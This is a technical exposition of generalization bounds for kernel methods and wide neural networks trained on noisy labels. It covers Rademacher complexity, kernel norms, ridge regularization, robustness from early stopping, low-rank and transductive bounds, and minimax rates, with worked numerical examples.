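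### Rademacher complexity

To write the Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ of functions as a formula, let $\tau_i$ be the random label, $+1$ or $-1$, of training input $i$, and let $\mathbb E_\tau$ be the average over all draws of these signs:

$$R(\mathcal F) = \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb E_\tau \Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \sum_i \tau_i f(x_i) \Big].$$

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because a fixed function agrees with random signs only by chance.

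Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{population loss} \leq \text{training loss} + 2R(\mathcal F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Random signs come from imagining a second sample of $n$ examples. If a function has much lower loss on the first sample than on the second, that advantage must depend on which example landed in which sample. Swapping the $i$th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of their difference in loss, and both arrangements are equally likely, so the gap between the samples behaves like a correlation with random signs.

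The population loss uses labels from the same source as the training labels, so training on noisy labels gives a bound on the error against noisy test labels. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, it is 0.41 with 100 examples and 0.04 with 10,000. The figures below omit this term.

The class of all functions that a large network can compute has a complexity too high to be useful, as the random-label experiments showed. A smaller class works better. For a model $f(x) = \langle \phi(x), \theta \rangle$ that is linear in its features, the norm of $f$ is the length of the shortest $\theta$ that produces it. Let the class contain all functions with norm at most $B$. Then

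$$\sum_i \tau_i f(x_i) = \Big\langle \theta, \sum_i \tau_i \phi(x_i) \Big\rangle \leq B\, \Big\| \sum_i \tau_i \phi(x_i) \Big\|.$$

The squared length on the right is $\sum_{i,j} \tau_i \tau_j k(x_i, x_j)$. Terms with $i \neq j$ average to zero over the random signs, and the rest add up to the trace of $K$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, so

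$$R \leq \frac{B\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} K}}{n},$$

which is $B/\sqrt n$ when every input has similarity 1 with itself. The number of parameters does not appear. A model with a billion features and a norm of 1 has complexity at most 0.1 on 100 examples.

### The norm needed to fit a set of labels

How large must $B$ be to include a function that fits the labels $y$ exactly? Gradient descent from zero moves the parameters by $\eta\sum_j r_j \phi(x_j)$ at each step, and after $t$ steps the residual is $(I-\eta K)^t y$. Summing over all steps gives

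$$\theta = \sum_j \alpha_j \phi(x_j), \qquad \alpha = \sum_{t} \eta (I - \eta K)^t y = K^{-1} y.$$

The squared length of this $\theta$ is $\alpha^\top K \alpha = y^\top K^{-1} y$. No other exact fit is shorter. Any other $\theta$ that fits the labels differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to every $\phi(x_j)$, which can only add length. In the eigendirections of $K$,

$$y^\top K^{-1} y = \sum_i \frac{\langle u_i, y\rangle^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

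The squared norm of the learned function is a sum over the eigendirections of the kernel matrix. Each term is the squared component of the labels along that direction, divided by its eigenvalue. Label patterns along directions with small eigenvalues therefore increase the norm far more than patterns of the same size along directions with large eigenvalues.

Two nearly identical inputs show why. If their similarity is 0.99, the eigenvector that separates them has eigenvalue 0.01. Equal labels have no component along this eigenvector. If one label is wrong, the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the squared norm is $2/0.01 = 200$, because the function has to change steeply between two inputs that are almost the same under the kernel.

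With zero training loss, the bound becomes $2\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y / n}$ for a kernel with ones on its diagonal. For the two-group example, with 100 inputs and with 10,000, it gives:

| Labels | Squared norm, 100 inputs | Bound, 100 inputs | Bound, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 2% wrong | 41.5 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 20% wrong | 320.9 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Random | 490 | 4.43 | 4.47 |

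The loss never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. One wrong label in every 50 is enough to make the bound vacuous. More data improves the bound for clean labels but not for noisy ones, because each new wrong label adds to the squared norm.

A different kernel would not help much. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2 \sum_i 1/\lambda_i$ to the squared norm on average. When the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are 1, its eigenvalues sum to $n$, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they all equal 1. The noise therefore adds at least $\sigma^2 n$ on average, which makes the bound at least $2\sigma$. For random label flips with probability $p$, $\sigma^2 = 4p(1-p)$, so $2\sigma$ reaches 1 at a flip rate of about 7%.

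### The theorem for two-layer networks

Arora and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for the two-layer network whose training speed they had analysed. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1 and labels between $-1$ and $1$. The kernel that belongs to this network in the limit of infinite width is

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\langle x, x'\rangle\, \big(\pi - \arccos \langle x, x' \rangle\big)}{2\pi}.$$

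With $K$ as its matrix, the population loss after enough training is, with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\, y^\top K^{-1} y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The factor is $\sqrt 2$ rather than 2 because this kernel has $1/2$ on its diagonal. Putting the two-group matrix into the formula without rescaling it gives 0.22 for clean labels and 2.5 for 20% flips. The rescaled values are the 0.32 and 3.58 in the table.

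In the proof, Arora and colleagues show that, for any training input, few units of a wide enough network switch on or off during training, so the linear approximation holds. Together, the weights move at most $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}$ plus small errors. The trained network thus lies in a small ball around its starting point, and networks in that ball have nearly the same Rademacher complexity as linear functions of the same norm.

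The width does not appear in the bound, but the theorem requires it to be very large. The width must exceed $\kappa^{-2}$ times an unspecified polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_{\min}$ and $1/\delta$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ and $\kappa$ is the scale of the random starting weights. The scale $\kappa$ must be no larger than about $\lambda_{\min}\delta/n$.

The bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ for targets that satisfy $y^\top K^{-1} y \leq M$, where $M$ does not grow with $n$. If $y_i = \langle \beta, x_i \rangle^q$, where $q$ is 1 or an even number, the square root of $y^\top K^{-1} y$ is at most $3q\|\beta\|^q$. For a linear target with $\|\beta\| = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the main term is at most 0.04. This result excludes odd powers above 1 because the kernel equals $z/4 + z\arcsin(z)/(2\pi)$ with $z = \langle x, x' \rangle$, and its power series contains only $z$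 and even powers.

Arora and colleagues took two classes of MNIST handwritten digits and two classes of CIFAR photographs, with 10,000 training images for each task. They gave random labels to a growing portion of both the training and test images, and trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to convergence. The quantity $\sqrt{2y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$ rose with the portion of random labels and nearly followed the trend of the test error. Anyone can compute it before training, and it differs between true and random labels, unlike the capacity of the whole network. However, Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that it becomes vacuous as a guarantee once the labels contain independent noise, so the experiment mainly supports using it to rank sets of labels.

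Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, suggest why real clean labels do well on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the squared projection of the labels onto each eigendirection, $\langle u_i, y \rangle^2$, was roughly proportional to $\lambda_i^2$, except in the top few directions. If $\langle u_i, y \rangle^2 = c\lambda_i^2$ held throughout, the sum $\sum_i \langle u_i, y \rangle^2 / \lambda_i$ would equal $c \operatorname{tr} K$, so tiny eigenvalues would not inflate it. They prove the relation for two close inputs whose labels differ by at most a constant times their distance. In that case, the eigenvalue for the direction separating the inputs is proportional to the angle between them, and the squared label difference is proportional to the square of that angle. Randomly flipping a label breaks this link, because close inputs can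 then have very different labels.

The improved bound is stated as of order $\operatorname{tr} K/n$, but the formula of Arora and colleagues has a square root, $\sqrt{2c \operatorname{tr} K/n}$. For a kernel with a constant diagonal, $\operatorname{tr} K/n$ does not shrink with more data, so any improvement has to come from $c$.

### Two penalties that keep the norm small

Since fitting the noise makes the norm explode, Hu and colleagues looked for ways to train to convergence without fitting it. They proposed two changes to the usual training objective, both controlled by a strength $\rho$. The first penalises the distance of the parameters from their random starting values $\theta_0$:

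$$\frac12 \sum_i \big(f(\theta, x_i) - \tilde y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

The other gives each training example its own trainable number $b_i$, which starts at zero:

$$\frac12 \sum_i \big(f(\theta, x_i) + \sqrt{\rho}\, b_i - \tilde y_i\big)^2.$$

Each $b_i$ is meant to fit the error in a wrong label so that the network does not have to. Predictions at test time use only the network, without the extra variables.

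In a wide network the two methods are the same. We assume that the linear approximation holds and that the initial output is zero, so $f(\theta, x) = \langle \phi(x), \theta - \theta_0 \rangle$. Hu and colleagues make the initial output zero by taking the suitably scaled difference between two identical copies of a network, which leaves the kernel unchanged. We run gradient descent on the objective with extra variables and write $a_i = f(\theta, x_i) + \sqrt\rho\, b_i - \tilde y_i$ for the misfit on example $i$.

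1. A step changes $\theta$ by $-\eta \sum_i a_i \phi(x_i)$ and each $b_i$ by $-\eta\sqrt\rho\, a_i$.
2. The change in $\theta$ is therefore always $\sum_i \phi(x_i)/\sqrt\rho$ times the change in $b_i$. Both start from zero movement, so $\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\sum_i b_i \phi(x_i)$ at every step.
3. Split $a_i$ into $f(\theta, x_i) - \tilde y_i$ and $\sqrt\rho\, b_i$. By step 2, the $b_i$ parts contribute $-\eta\sqrt\rho \sum_i b_i \phi(x_i) = -\eta\rho(\theta - \theta_0)$ to the change in $\theta$.
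4. The full change is $-\eta\sum_i (f(\theta, x_i) - \tilde y_i)\phi(x_i) - \eta\rho(\theta - \theta_0)$, which is exactly a gradient step on the objective with the distance penalty.

The parameters follow the same path under both methods. With a step size of at most $1/(\lambda_1 + \rho)$, they converge to the prediction

$$x \mapsto k(x, X)(K + \rho I)^{-1}\tilde y,$$

which is kernel ridge regression. On the training inputs, the extra variables take the part of the noisy labels that ridge leaves unfitted. At the best ridge strength for the two-group example, 3.8, the extra variables absorb 95% of whatever lies along the tail.

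In their experiments, Hu and colleagues found the two methods almost indistinguishable on a wide two-layer network. The methods differed somewhat on an eleven-layer network, possibly because of its finite width or because it was trained on random batches.

### A guarantee on clean data from noisy labels

Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on the clean population loss of the ridge solution. Their theorem assumes additive noise with mean zero and thin tails, independent from one example to the next, and allows its distribution to depend on the input. With a kernel whose diagonal entries are 1, the main terms of the proof come to

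$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt\rho}{2} + 2\Big) \sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{n}} + \frac{5\sigma}{2\sqrt\rho},$$

and the remaining terms vanish as $n$ grows. The vector $y$ here holds the clean labels, even though the training algorithm never has access to them.

On the training set, the ridge solution differs from the clean labels because it leaves part of the signal unfitted and fits part of the noise. The inequality $(\lambda + \rho)^2 \geq 4\lambda\rho$ limits both errors. The unfitted fraction of the signal, $\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$, is at most $\frac12\sqrt{\rho/\lambda}$, which gives the term $\frac{\sqrt\rho}{2}\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y/n}$. The fitted fraction of the noise is at most $\frac12\sqrt{\lambda/\rho}$, which gives $\sigma/(2\sqrt\rho)$. The remaining terms of the bound come from the norm of the learned function through Rademacher complexity.

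The ridge penalty limits how much noise can increase the norm. When a model interpolates, a unit of squared noise along an eigendirection adds $1/\lambda_i$ to the squared norm, which grows without limit as $\lambda_i$ shrinks. Under ridge it adds $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \rho)^2$, which is always less than $1/\rho$. In the two-group example with 20% wrong labels, a penalty strength of 3.8 reduces the squared norm from 320.9 to about 1.5.

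With 10,000 inputs and a ridge strength of 100, we can put the actual norm and training error of the ridge solution into the Rademacher bound, which then guarantees a clean classification error of at most about 6%. The bound for interpolation gave no useful guarantee. The general theorem gives 44% for the same case because it uses worst-case inequalities.

If $y^\top K^{-1} y$ stays bounded as the data grow, the best $\rho$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$, and the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound then requires sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much with clean labels and no penalty.

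For two classes with labels flipped at rate $p$, the theorem becomes a bound on the clean classification error:

$$\frac{\sqrt\rho + O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{n}} + \frac{1}{1-2p}\, O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{p}{\rho}}\Big),$$

again plus terms that vanish with $n$. The flip rate is absent from the first term because flipping shrinks the signal by $1-2p$, and converting the loss into a classification error divides by the same factor. In the noise term, $\sqrt p/(1-2p)$ is 0.40 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.75 at 20%, 3.2 at 40% and 6.7 at 45%. It has no limit as the rate approaches one half, where the labels carry no information.

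With more than two classes, $1-2p$ is replaced by the smallest gap between the probability that a label stays correct and the probability that it changes to a particular wrong class. At 40% noise over ten classes, that gap is 0.56 for symmetric noise and 0.2 for pair noise, where all the errors in a class go to one other class.

The guarantee depends on the clean labels having a small norm. Including the ten exceptions from the earlier calculation raises their squared norm from 2.5 to 182.

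These bounds all rely on a fixed kernel. Hu and colleagues think their largest network, trained on ten-class CIFAR-10, was probably outside that regime, and they do not explain its good results. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound of the same form, a norm times the square root of a trace, but with a kernel accumulated along the path of training. This bound, which was not designed for noisy labels, correlated well with the gap between training and test loss for a standard network on CIFAR-10.

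### When interpolation does no harm

In the two-group example, the norm bound for an interpolating model with 20% wrong labels is 3.58. The model nevertheless classifies every new input correctly, although it reproduces all 20 wrong labels on the training set. A new input from the first group has similarity 0.8 with each of the group's 50 training inputs and 0 with the other training inputs. Forty of the group's training inputs have the label $+1$ and ten have $-1$, so the model predicts $0.8 \times 30/40.2 \approx 0.597$, close to the signal of 0.6.

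This happens because the kernel gives every input a private feature, which accounts for the remaining 0.2 of the input's similarity with itself. The model memorises each wrong label mostly through that feature. No new input shares it, so the private features have no effect on new predictions, although they make up almost all of the norm. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) similarly describes harmless interpolation as noise trapped in directions that are invisible at test time.

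Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found the same mismatch in experiments. They trained Gaussian-kernel classifiers on artificial data with 50 coordinates and two well-separated classes. Adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the solution more than tenfold, yet the test error stayed near the lowest achievable. They also proved that, for Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, the norm of any function that fits the $n$ training labels with a margin grows at least as fast as $e^{Bn^{1/d}}$, where $B$ is a constant and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Bounds that grow as a power of the norm and shrink only as a power of $n$ therefore diverge as $n$ increases. They add that a useful bound would need very accurate constants, because with heavy label noise the best possible error is close to that of random guessing.

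Bartlett and Long show that the difficulty goes beyond this bound. For linear regression with the smallest-norm interpolating solution, they consider any error bound that depends only on the learned function, the number of examples and the confidence level. If such a bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and does not worsen sharply with more data, it must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

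The proof compares two situations. In the first, test inputs are always new, and memorised noise does no harm. In the second, test inputs come from the same finite pool as the training inputs, so many memorised inputs appear again with fresh labels. The learned functions look the same in both, so a bound that is valid in the second, where memorised noise does harm, must also be large in the first. In the two-group example, too, the interpolating model would misclassify 20% of new inputs if they were copies of the training inputs.

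*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes a norm-based bound work by considering only functions with zero training error, in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. For every such function with norm at most $B$, the squared error on noisy test labels is at most about $B^2 T/n$, where $T$ is the part of the inputs' variance that lies outside the top directions. The leading constant of 1 matters because a constant of 4 would quadruple the predicted noise level. The theorem does not cover the two-group example, whose features are not Gaussian, but the formula is still close there. With $B^2 = 320.9$, $T = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, it gives 0.642, and the noise variance is 0.64.

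This does not contradict Bartlett and Long, whose theorem does not cover bounds that use the training error. The approach does not always give a tight bound, however. In a model with random features and noisy labels, *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) shows that the excess error vanishes as the amount of data grows, while the worst-case error over interpolating functions of similar norm stays above the noise level by a constant. The ordinary bound, which also covers functions that do not interpolate, grows without limit.

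## Proved bounds based on low-rank structure

Every wrong label that an interpolating model fits adds to its norm, so norm-based bounds stay large for noisy labels however much data there is. A different argument is possible when the target is low-rank, meaning that the clean labels lie along a few top eigendirections of the kernel matrix. A learner can then fit only those directions and avoid fitting most of the noise.

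### The r/n argument

For hard truncation to the top $r$ eigendirections, the earlier formula for the expected error against the signal on the training inputs becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i>r} s_i^2 + \frac{r\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The sum is the signal that truncation discards, which is zero if the target lies entirely in the span of the top $r$ directions. The other term is the noise that truncation fits. It is a fraction $r/n$ of the total noise because random noise spreads evenly over all $n$ directions. Including one more direction helps only if its squared signal exceeds $\sigma^2$.

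In the two-group example with 20% flipped labels, $r = 2$ and the error is 0.0128, as found earlier. Truncation predicts the average of each group's 50 noisy labels, which has variance $0.64/50 = 0.0128$. A new input from either group gets almost the same prediction as that group's training inputs, so here the argument also applies to new inputs. With 10,000 inputs in the same two groups, the error falls to 0.000128.

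The argument assumes that label errors average to zero and that the eigendirections do not depend on them. Error is also measured against the signal, which random flips have already shrunk. If error is measured against the full-size clean labels instead, flipping a fraction $p$ of a group's labels puts a share $p$ of the squared change along the top direction that is constant within the group, whatever the group's size. For example, flipping 10 of 50 labels changes the label vector by $\pm 2$ in ten places, a squared length of 40, of which 8, or 20%, lies along that direction. A guarantee that the model predicts the clean labels therefore has to limit this shift as well as the random remainder.

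### Clustered inputs with corrupted labels

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a neural network. The inputs have length 1 and form $M$ clusters of roughly equal size, with every input within a distance $a$ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster share one clean label, a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the labels of different classes differ by at least $\Delta$. In each cluster, an adversary may change up to a fraction $p$ of the labels, each to the label of any other class.

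The network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the hidden layer, from a random start. The conditions involve two numbers that describe the cluster centres. One is $\lambda_c$, the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel matrix for the $M$ centres, which approaches zero when two centres nearly coincide. The other is $s$, the largest singular value of the table of centres, and $s^2$ lies between 1 and $M$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires:

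- a width of at least $M^2 s^4/\lambda_c^4$ units;
- a cluster radius $a$ of at most $\Delta\lambda_c^2/M^2$;
- a corrupted fraction $p$ of at most $\Delta/8$ in each cluster, exactly as stated;
- about $s^2/\lambda_c$ steps of gradient descent.

After that many steps, with probability very close to 1, the class label nearest to the network's output is the true one for every input within $a$ of a cluster centre. This includes every training input, so the network corrects all the wrong labels.

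Neither the required width nor the number of steps depends on the number of examples, $n$. For ten clusters with well-spread centres, the required width is between 100 and 10,000 units, ignoring constant factors, whereas Arora and colleagues' theorem on training speed requires a width that grows at least as fast as $n^7$. The number of steps stays fixed because the top eigenvalues all grow in proportion to the cluster size, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest of them stays the same.

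The cap $p \leq \Delta/8$ follows from the shift described above. A network that has fitted only the top directions predicts roughly the average label of each cluster. A changed label moves by at most 2, so the average moves by at most $2p$, which is at most $\Delta/4$ under the cap. The nearest class label is still the true one if the average moves by less than $\Delta/2$, so this leaves $\Delta/4$ for the network's own errors.

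With two classes labelled $\pm 1$, $\Delta$ is 2 and the theorem tolerates 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten classes spaced evenly between $-1$ and $1$, $\Delta$ is $2/9$ and the tolerance drops to 2.8%. It drops because the classes are placed on a line. With one output per class, the average label of a cluster would still be largest at the true class as long as fewer than half of its labels were wrong, but the theorem does not cover that encoding.

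Li and colleagues also show that the weights must move far from their starting values to fit a wrong label. If two inputs are at most $a$ apart and their labels differ by at least $\Delta$, any weights that fit both labels lie at least a constant times $\Delta/a$ from the start, apart from a small correction. This is because the output has to change steeply between the two inputs, and the weights must move in proportion to the steepness. By contrast, the early-stopped network moves by a multiple of $\sqrt{M/\lambda_c}$, plus a term that grows with the cluster radius and the number of steps. For ten clusters with $\lambda_c = 1$ and the largest radius allowed, the early-stopped network moves a distance of about 3, while fitting the wrong label requires at least 100, ignoring constants.

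This is a lower bound on what is needed to fit wrong labels. It does not prove that fitting them harms predictions on new inputs, and in the two-group example fitting them does no such harm.

The guarantee covers only inputs near cluster centres. It also requires every input in a cluster to have the same clean label, which rules out the ten exceptions in the earlier calculation. The clusters must be very tight. For inputs of length 1, with ten clusters, two classes and $\lambda_c = 1$, the radius can be at most 0.02 times an unspecified constant. If the radius is zero, the required width falls to $M s^2/\lambda_c^2$, up to constants and logarithms. The network then cannot fit the wrong labels, because it gives identical inputs the same output.

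### Splitting the Jacobian at a cut-off

The proof by Li and colleagues uses the network's Jacobian, a table of gradients with one row for each output on each training input and one column for each parameter. The kernel matrix is the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose, so the Jacobian's singular values are the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues, and its left singular vectors are the kernel's eigendirections. When the inputs are clustered, the Jacobian has a few large singular values and many small ones.

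Oymak and colleagues replace the cluster assumption with a cut-off $\alpha$ on the singular values. Directions above the cut-off count as the top eigendirections and the others as the tail. The theorem covers a one-hidden-layer network with $C$ outputs, one per class, and a label vector $y$ of squared length $n$. Write $y_{\text{tail}}$ for the part of $y$ in the tail. After a number of steps proportional to $\Gamma/\alpha^2$, where $\Gamma \geq 1$ sets the length of training, the classification error on new inputs is with high probability at most

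$$\frac{2\|y_{\text{tail}}\|}{\sqrt n} + \frac{12B\sqrt C}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{top}} \frac{\langle u_i, y\rangle^2}{\lambda_i}} + \frac{\Gamma}{\alpha}\|y_{\text{tail}}\|\right) + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the slope and curvature of the activation function.

The term $2\|y_{\text{tail}}\|/\sqrt n$ accounts for labels the network leaves unfitted. It equals twice the square root of one minus the alignment, so the bound is vacuous when the alignment is 75% or less. Even at 99% alignment, the term is 0.2.

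The bracket limits how far the weights move from their starting values, which controls the complexity of the network. The sum over the top directions is the norm formula $y^\top K^{-1}y$ without the tail. Every eigenvalue in this sum is at least $\alpha^2$, so it cannot become extremely large as the full formula does. The $\Gamma/\alpha$ term is the distance the weights can move along tail directions before training stops.

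The smaller terms include $2e^{-\Gamma}$ for the part of the top directions that is still unfitted, a term for the network not being exactly linear in its parameters, and a term for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The sampling term alone is about 0.1 for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence.

A lower cut-off moves more directions into the top, which leaves less of the labels unfitted, but it also lets the weights move farther and requires a wider network. The required width grows as the inverse eighth power of the cut-off, so halving the cut-off multiplies the width by 256 and allows four times as many steps. At a fixed cut-off (relative to the scale of the data), the width only has to grow as $\log n$, so the guarantee can cover a fairly small network if the labels align well enough. If the cut-off drops to the smallest singular value, the tail is empty and the bound becomes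 a version of the norm bound of Arora and colleagues, with a correspondingly large width.

This theorem, unlike that of Li and colleagues, does not separate clean labels from wrong ones. The training and test labels come from the same distribution, so if the training labels are noisy, the test labels are too. The noise counts as part of $y$, and most of it falls in the tail. In the two-group example with 5% wrong labels, the first term of the bound alone is 0.61, although a model that predicts every clean label would disagree with only 5% of the noisy test labels. The theorem therefore explains why well-aligned labels are easier to learn but gives no useful guarantee against noise.

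A second version of the bound holds for any starting weights, including those of a pretrained network. It replaces $y$ with the difference between the network's initial outputs and the labels, and uses the Jacobian at the starting weights. If training improved the alignment, applying this version to the weights reached partway through training would give a tighter bound. Oymak and colleagues saw the alignment improve in experiments but did not prove that it does.

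Their worked case is a Gaussian mixture of $C$ classes with $q$ clusters each, in which inputs scatter around cluster centres of length 1. With no scatter there are only $Cq$ distinct inputs. With $C$ outputs for each, the Jacobian has rank at most $C^2q$, and the labels lie wholly in its top space. For a small scatter, Oymak and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^2 q}{n\lambda_c}}.$$

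This is the square root of an $r/n$ ratio, with $r = C^2q$. With ten classes of ten clusters each, 50,000 examples and $\lambda_c = 1$, it is 0.14, ignoring constants. The required width does not depend on $n$, but it is at least of order $C^8q^4$, or $10^{12}$ units in this example. The scatter must also be at most about $C/n$, or 0.0002. This limit shrinks as $n$ grows, so the $1/\sqrt n$ rate applies to ever tighter clusters, not to a fixed distribution with more data.

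### Inputs known in advance

In transductive learning, the learner has all the inputs from the start but labels for only some of them, and it predicts the missing labels. In a citation network, for example, every paper and every citation is known, but only some papers have a subject label. The learner can therefore compute the kernel matrix for all the inputs, including those it will be tested on.

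Wang and Yang (2024), in *Low-Rank Graph Contrastive Learning for Node Classification*, use this setting to encourage low rank directly. They first train a neural network, without labels, to produce a table $H$ of features for the $N$ nodes of a graph. Training makes each node's features similar across two altered copies of the graph. The loss also includes a penalty called the truncated nuclear norm, which is the sum $S_r$ of all eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $K = HH^\top$ after the $r$-th. A linear classifier then learns from the features and the labels. The aim is to keep the top eigenvectors, where clean labels tend to lie, and shrink the eigenvalues of the rest. The same tendency of clean labels motivates the graph augmentation method in *Diffusion on Graph* (2025).

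For $m$ randomly chosen labelled nodes and $u$ test nodes, Wang and Yang bound the squared test loss after $t$ steps, with probability at least $1 - e^{-x}$, by

$$\frac{c_0}{m}\big\|(I - \eta K)^t Y\big\| + c_1 r\Big(\frac1u + \frac1m\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{S_r}{u}} + \sqrt{\frac{S_r}{m}} + \frac{c_2 x}{u},$$

where $Y$ is the table of observed labels.

The term with $(I - \eta K)^t$ measures the residual left after $t$ steps of gradient descent. The term with $r$ grows with the number of top directions, much as in the $r/n$ argument. With 1,000 labelled nodes, 1,000 test nodes and $r = 20$, it is 0.04 before the constant. The terms with $S_r$ account for the remaining eigenvalues and are zero if the kernel has rank $r$. The last term accounts for the chance of an unlucky split.

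Because $K$ is not divided by $N$ here, the terms with $S_r$ shrink only if $S_r$ grows more slowly than the number of labelled nodes. If every node kept a private feature that accounted for 0.2 of its similarity with itself, as in the two-group example, $S_r$ would be about $0.2N$ and each of these terms would stay at 0.45 or more. The penalty pushes the private features towards zero, but it also changes the eigenvectors and the top eigenvalues. The constants $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on these, so a lower $S_r$ does not guarantee a lower bound.

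Wang and Yang describe the loss as the distance between the classifier's output and the projection of the observed labels onto the top $r$ eigenvectors. This projection differs from the clean labels because it includes whatever noise lies along those eigenvectors. For random noise, the $r/n$ argument can show that, on average, the projection differs from the expected labels only by the part of those labels outside the top $r$ eigenvectors and by a share $r/N$ of the noise. The argument is sounder here than for an ordinary network, because the features are learned without labels and so cannot adapt to wrong ones. The labels enter only through cross-validation, which sets $r$ and the penalty strength. Errors that favour one wrong class, as in pair noise, would still shift the projection.

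A larger gap is that the theorem does not cover the method as Wang and Yang run it. The gradient steps in the proof use the squared loss and the observed labels of all $N$ nodes, including the test nodes, but the classifier they describe minimises cross-entropy on the labelled nodes only.

The proof must also relate error on the labelled nodes to error on the test nodes. The usual arguments assume independent samples, but here both sets come from one fixed pool, so an unusually easy set of labelled nodes leaves harder ones for the test. Wang and Yang take this step from *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023). Yang proves a stronger result in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) by tracking the effect of swapping one labelled input with one test input. Of the two earlier bounds Yang compares,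 the first requires one set to be much larger than the square of the other's size, and the second has an extra logarithmic factor. The new kernel bound holds for any split without that factor. It treats the labels as fixed and does not distinguish clean labels from wrong ones.

### The least noise that any method takes in

A cleverer method than truncation might avoid paying for $r/n$ of the noise. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, show that no method can do much better in the worst case. They order the eigendirections by eigenvalue and observe the signal's coefficient $\theta_i$ along each one with added noise of variance $\tau$. For $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $\tau$ is $\sigma^2/n$. The effective span dimension is the smallest $k$ for which

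$$\sum_{i > k} \theta_i^2 \leq k\tau.$$

A signal's dimension $d$ is the smallest number of top directions a learner can keep so that the error from the signal it ignores is at most the error from the noise it fits. Truncation at the best cut-off has an error between $(d-1)\tau$ and $2d\tau$. For signals with dimension at most $k$, the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee, is $k\tau$ up to a constant factor.

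In the two-group example, the effective span dimension is 2 and $\tau$ is 0.0064, so the truncation error must lie between 0.0064 and 0.0256. The calculation above gave 0.0128. The ten exceptions put 0.1296 of squared signal in the tail. If the pattern that separates them comes last among the tail directions, the dimension rises to 21, and the best truncation has an error of at least 0.128.

The dimension depends on the order of the eigenvalues but not on their sizes, so using it requires no assumption about how fast they shrink. For random training inputs, Huang and colleagues replace the noise variance $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2$ plus the largest squared value of the target, because the random choice of inputs also adds error to the estimated coefficients. If labels of $\pm 1$ flip at rate $p$, this sum is $4p(1-p) + (1-2p)^2$, which equals 1 at every flip rate. Random flips therefore worsen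 this version of the bound only by shrinking the signal.

Because the order of the eigendirections matters, training can help by changing it. Huang and colleagues study a model in which the eigenvectors stay fixed but the eigenvalues are trainable. Each coefficient is a product of several parameters, and gradient descent increases the product faster where the observed coefficient is large, so directions with strong signal move up the order. Under certain conditions, with probability at least $1 - 4/n$, the effective span dimension at a particular stopping time is no larger than it was earlier in training.

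These conditions are demanding, because every coefficient must be clearly above or clearly below a threshold, and not too many strong directions may start out behind weak ones. With 10,000 examples and eigenvalues that sum to 1, the threshold is at least 56 times the standard deviation of the noise in a coefficient, which prevents a direction that contains only noise from rising by chance. The theorem also allows the dimension to stay the same. In a real network the eigenvectors change as well, and Huang and colleagues leave that case open.

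### Estimating eigenvectors from a finite sample

All of these arguments assume that the top eigenvectors of the training sample also describe new inputs. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, study when this holds for kernel ridge regression. They compare the kernel matrix of the actual sample with that of an imagined sample of the same size, chosen to give the best predictions. Call the difference between the two matrices $E$. By a standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, the angle between an eigenvector of one matrix and its counterpart in the other satisfies

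$$\sin(\text{angle}) \leq \frac{\|E\|}{\text{gap}},$$

where the gap is the distance from its eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue, taken from the other matrix.

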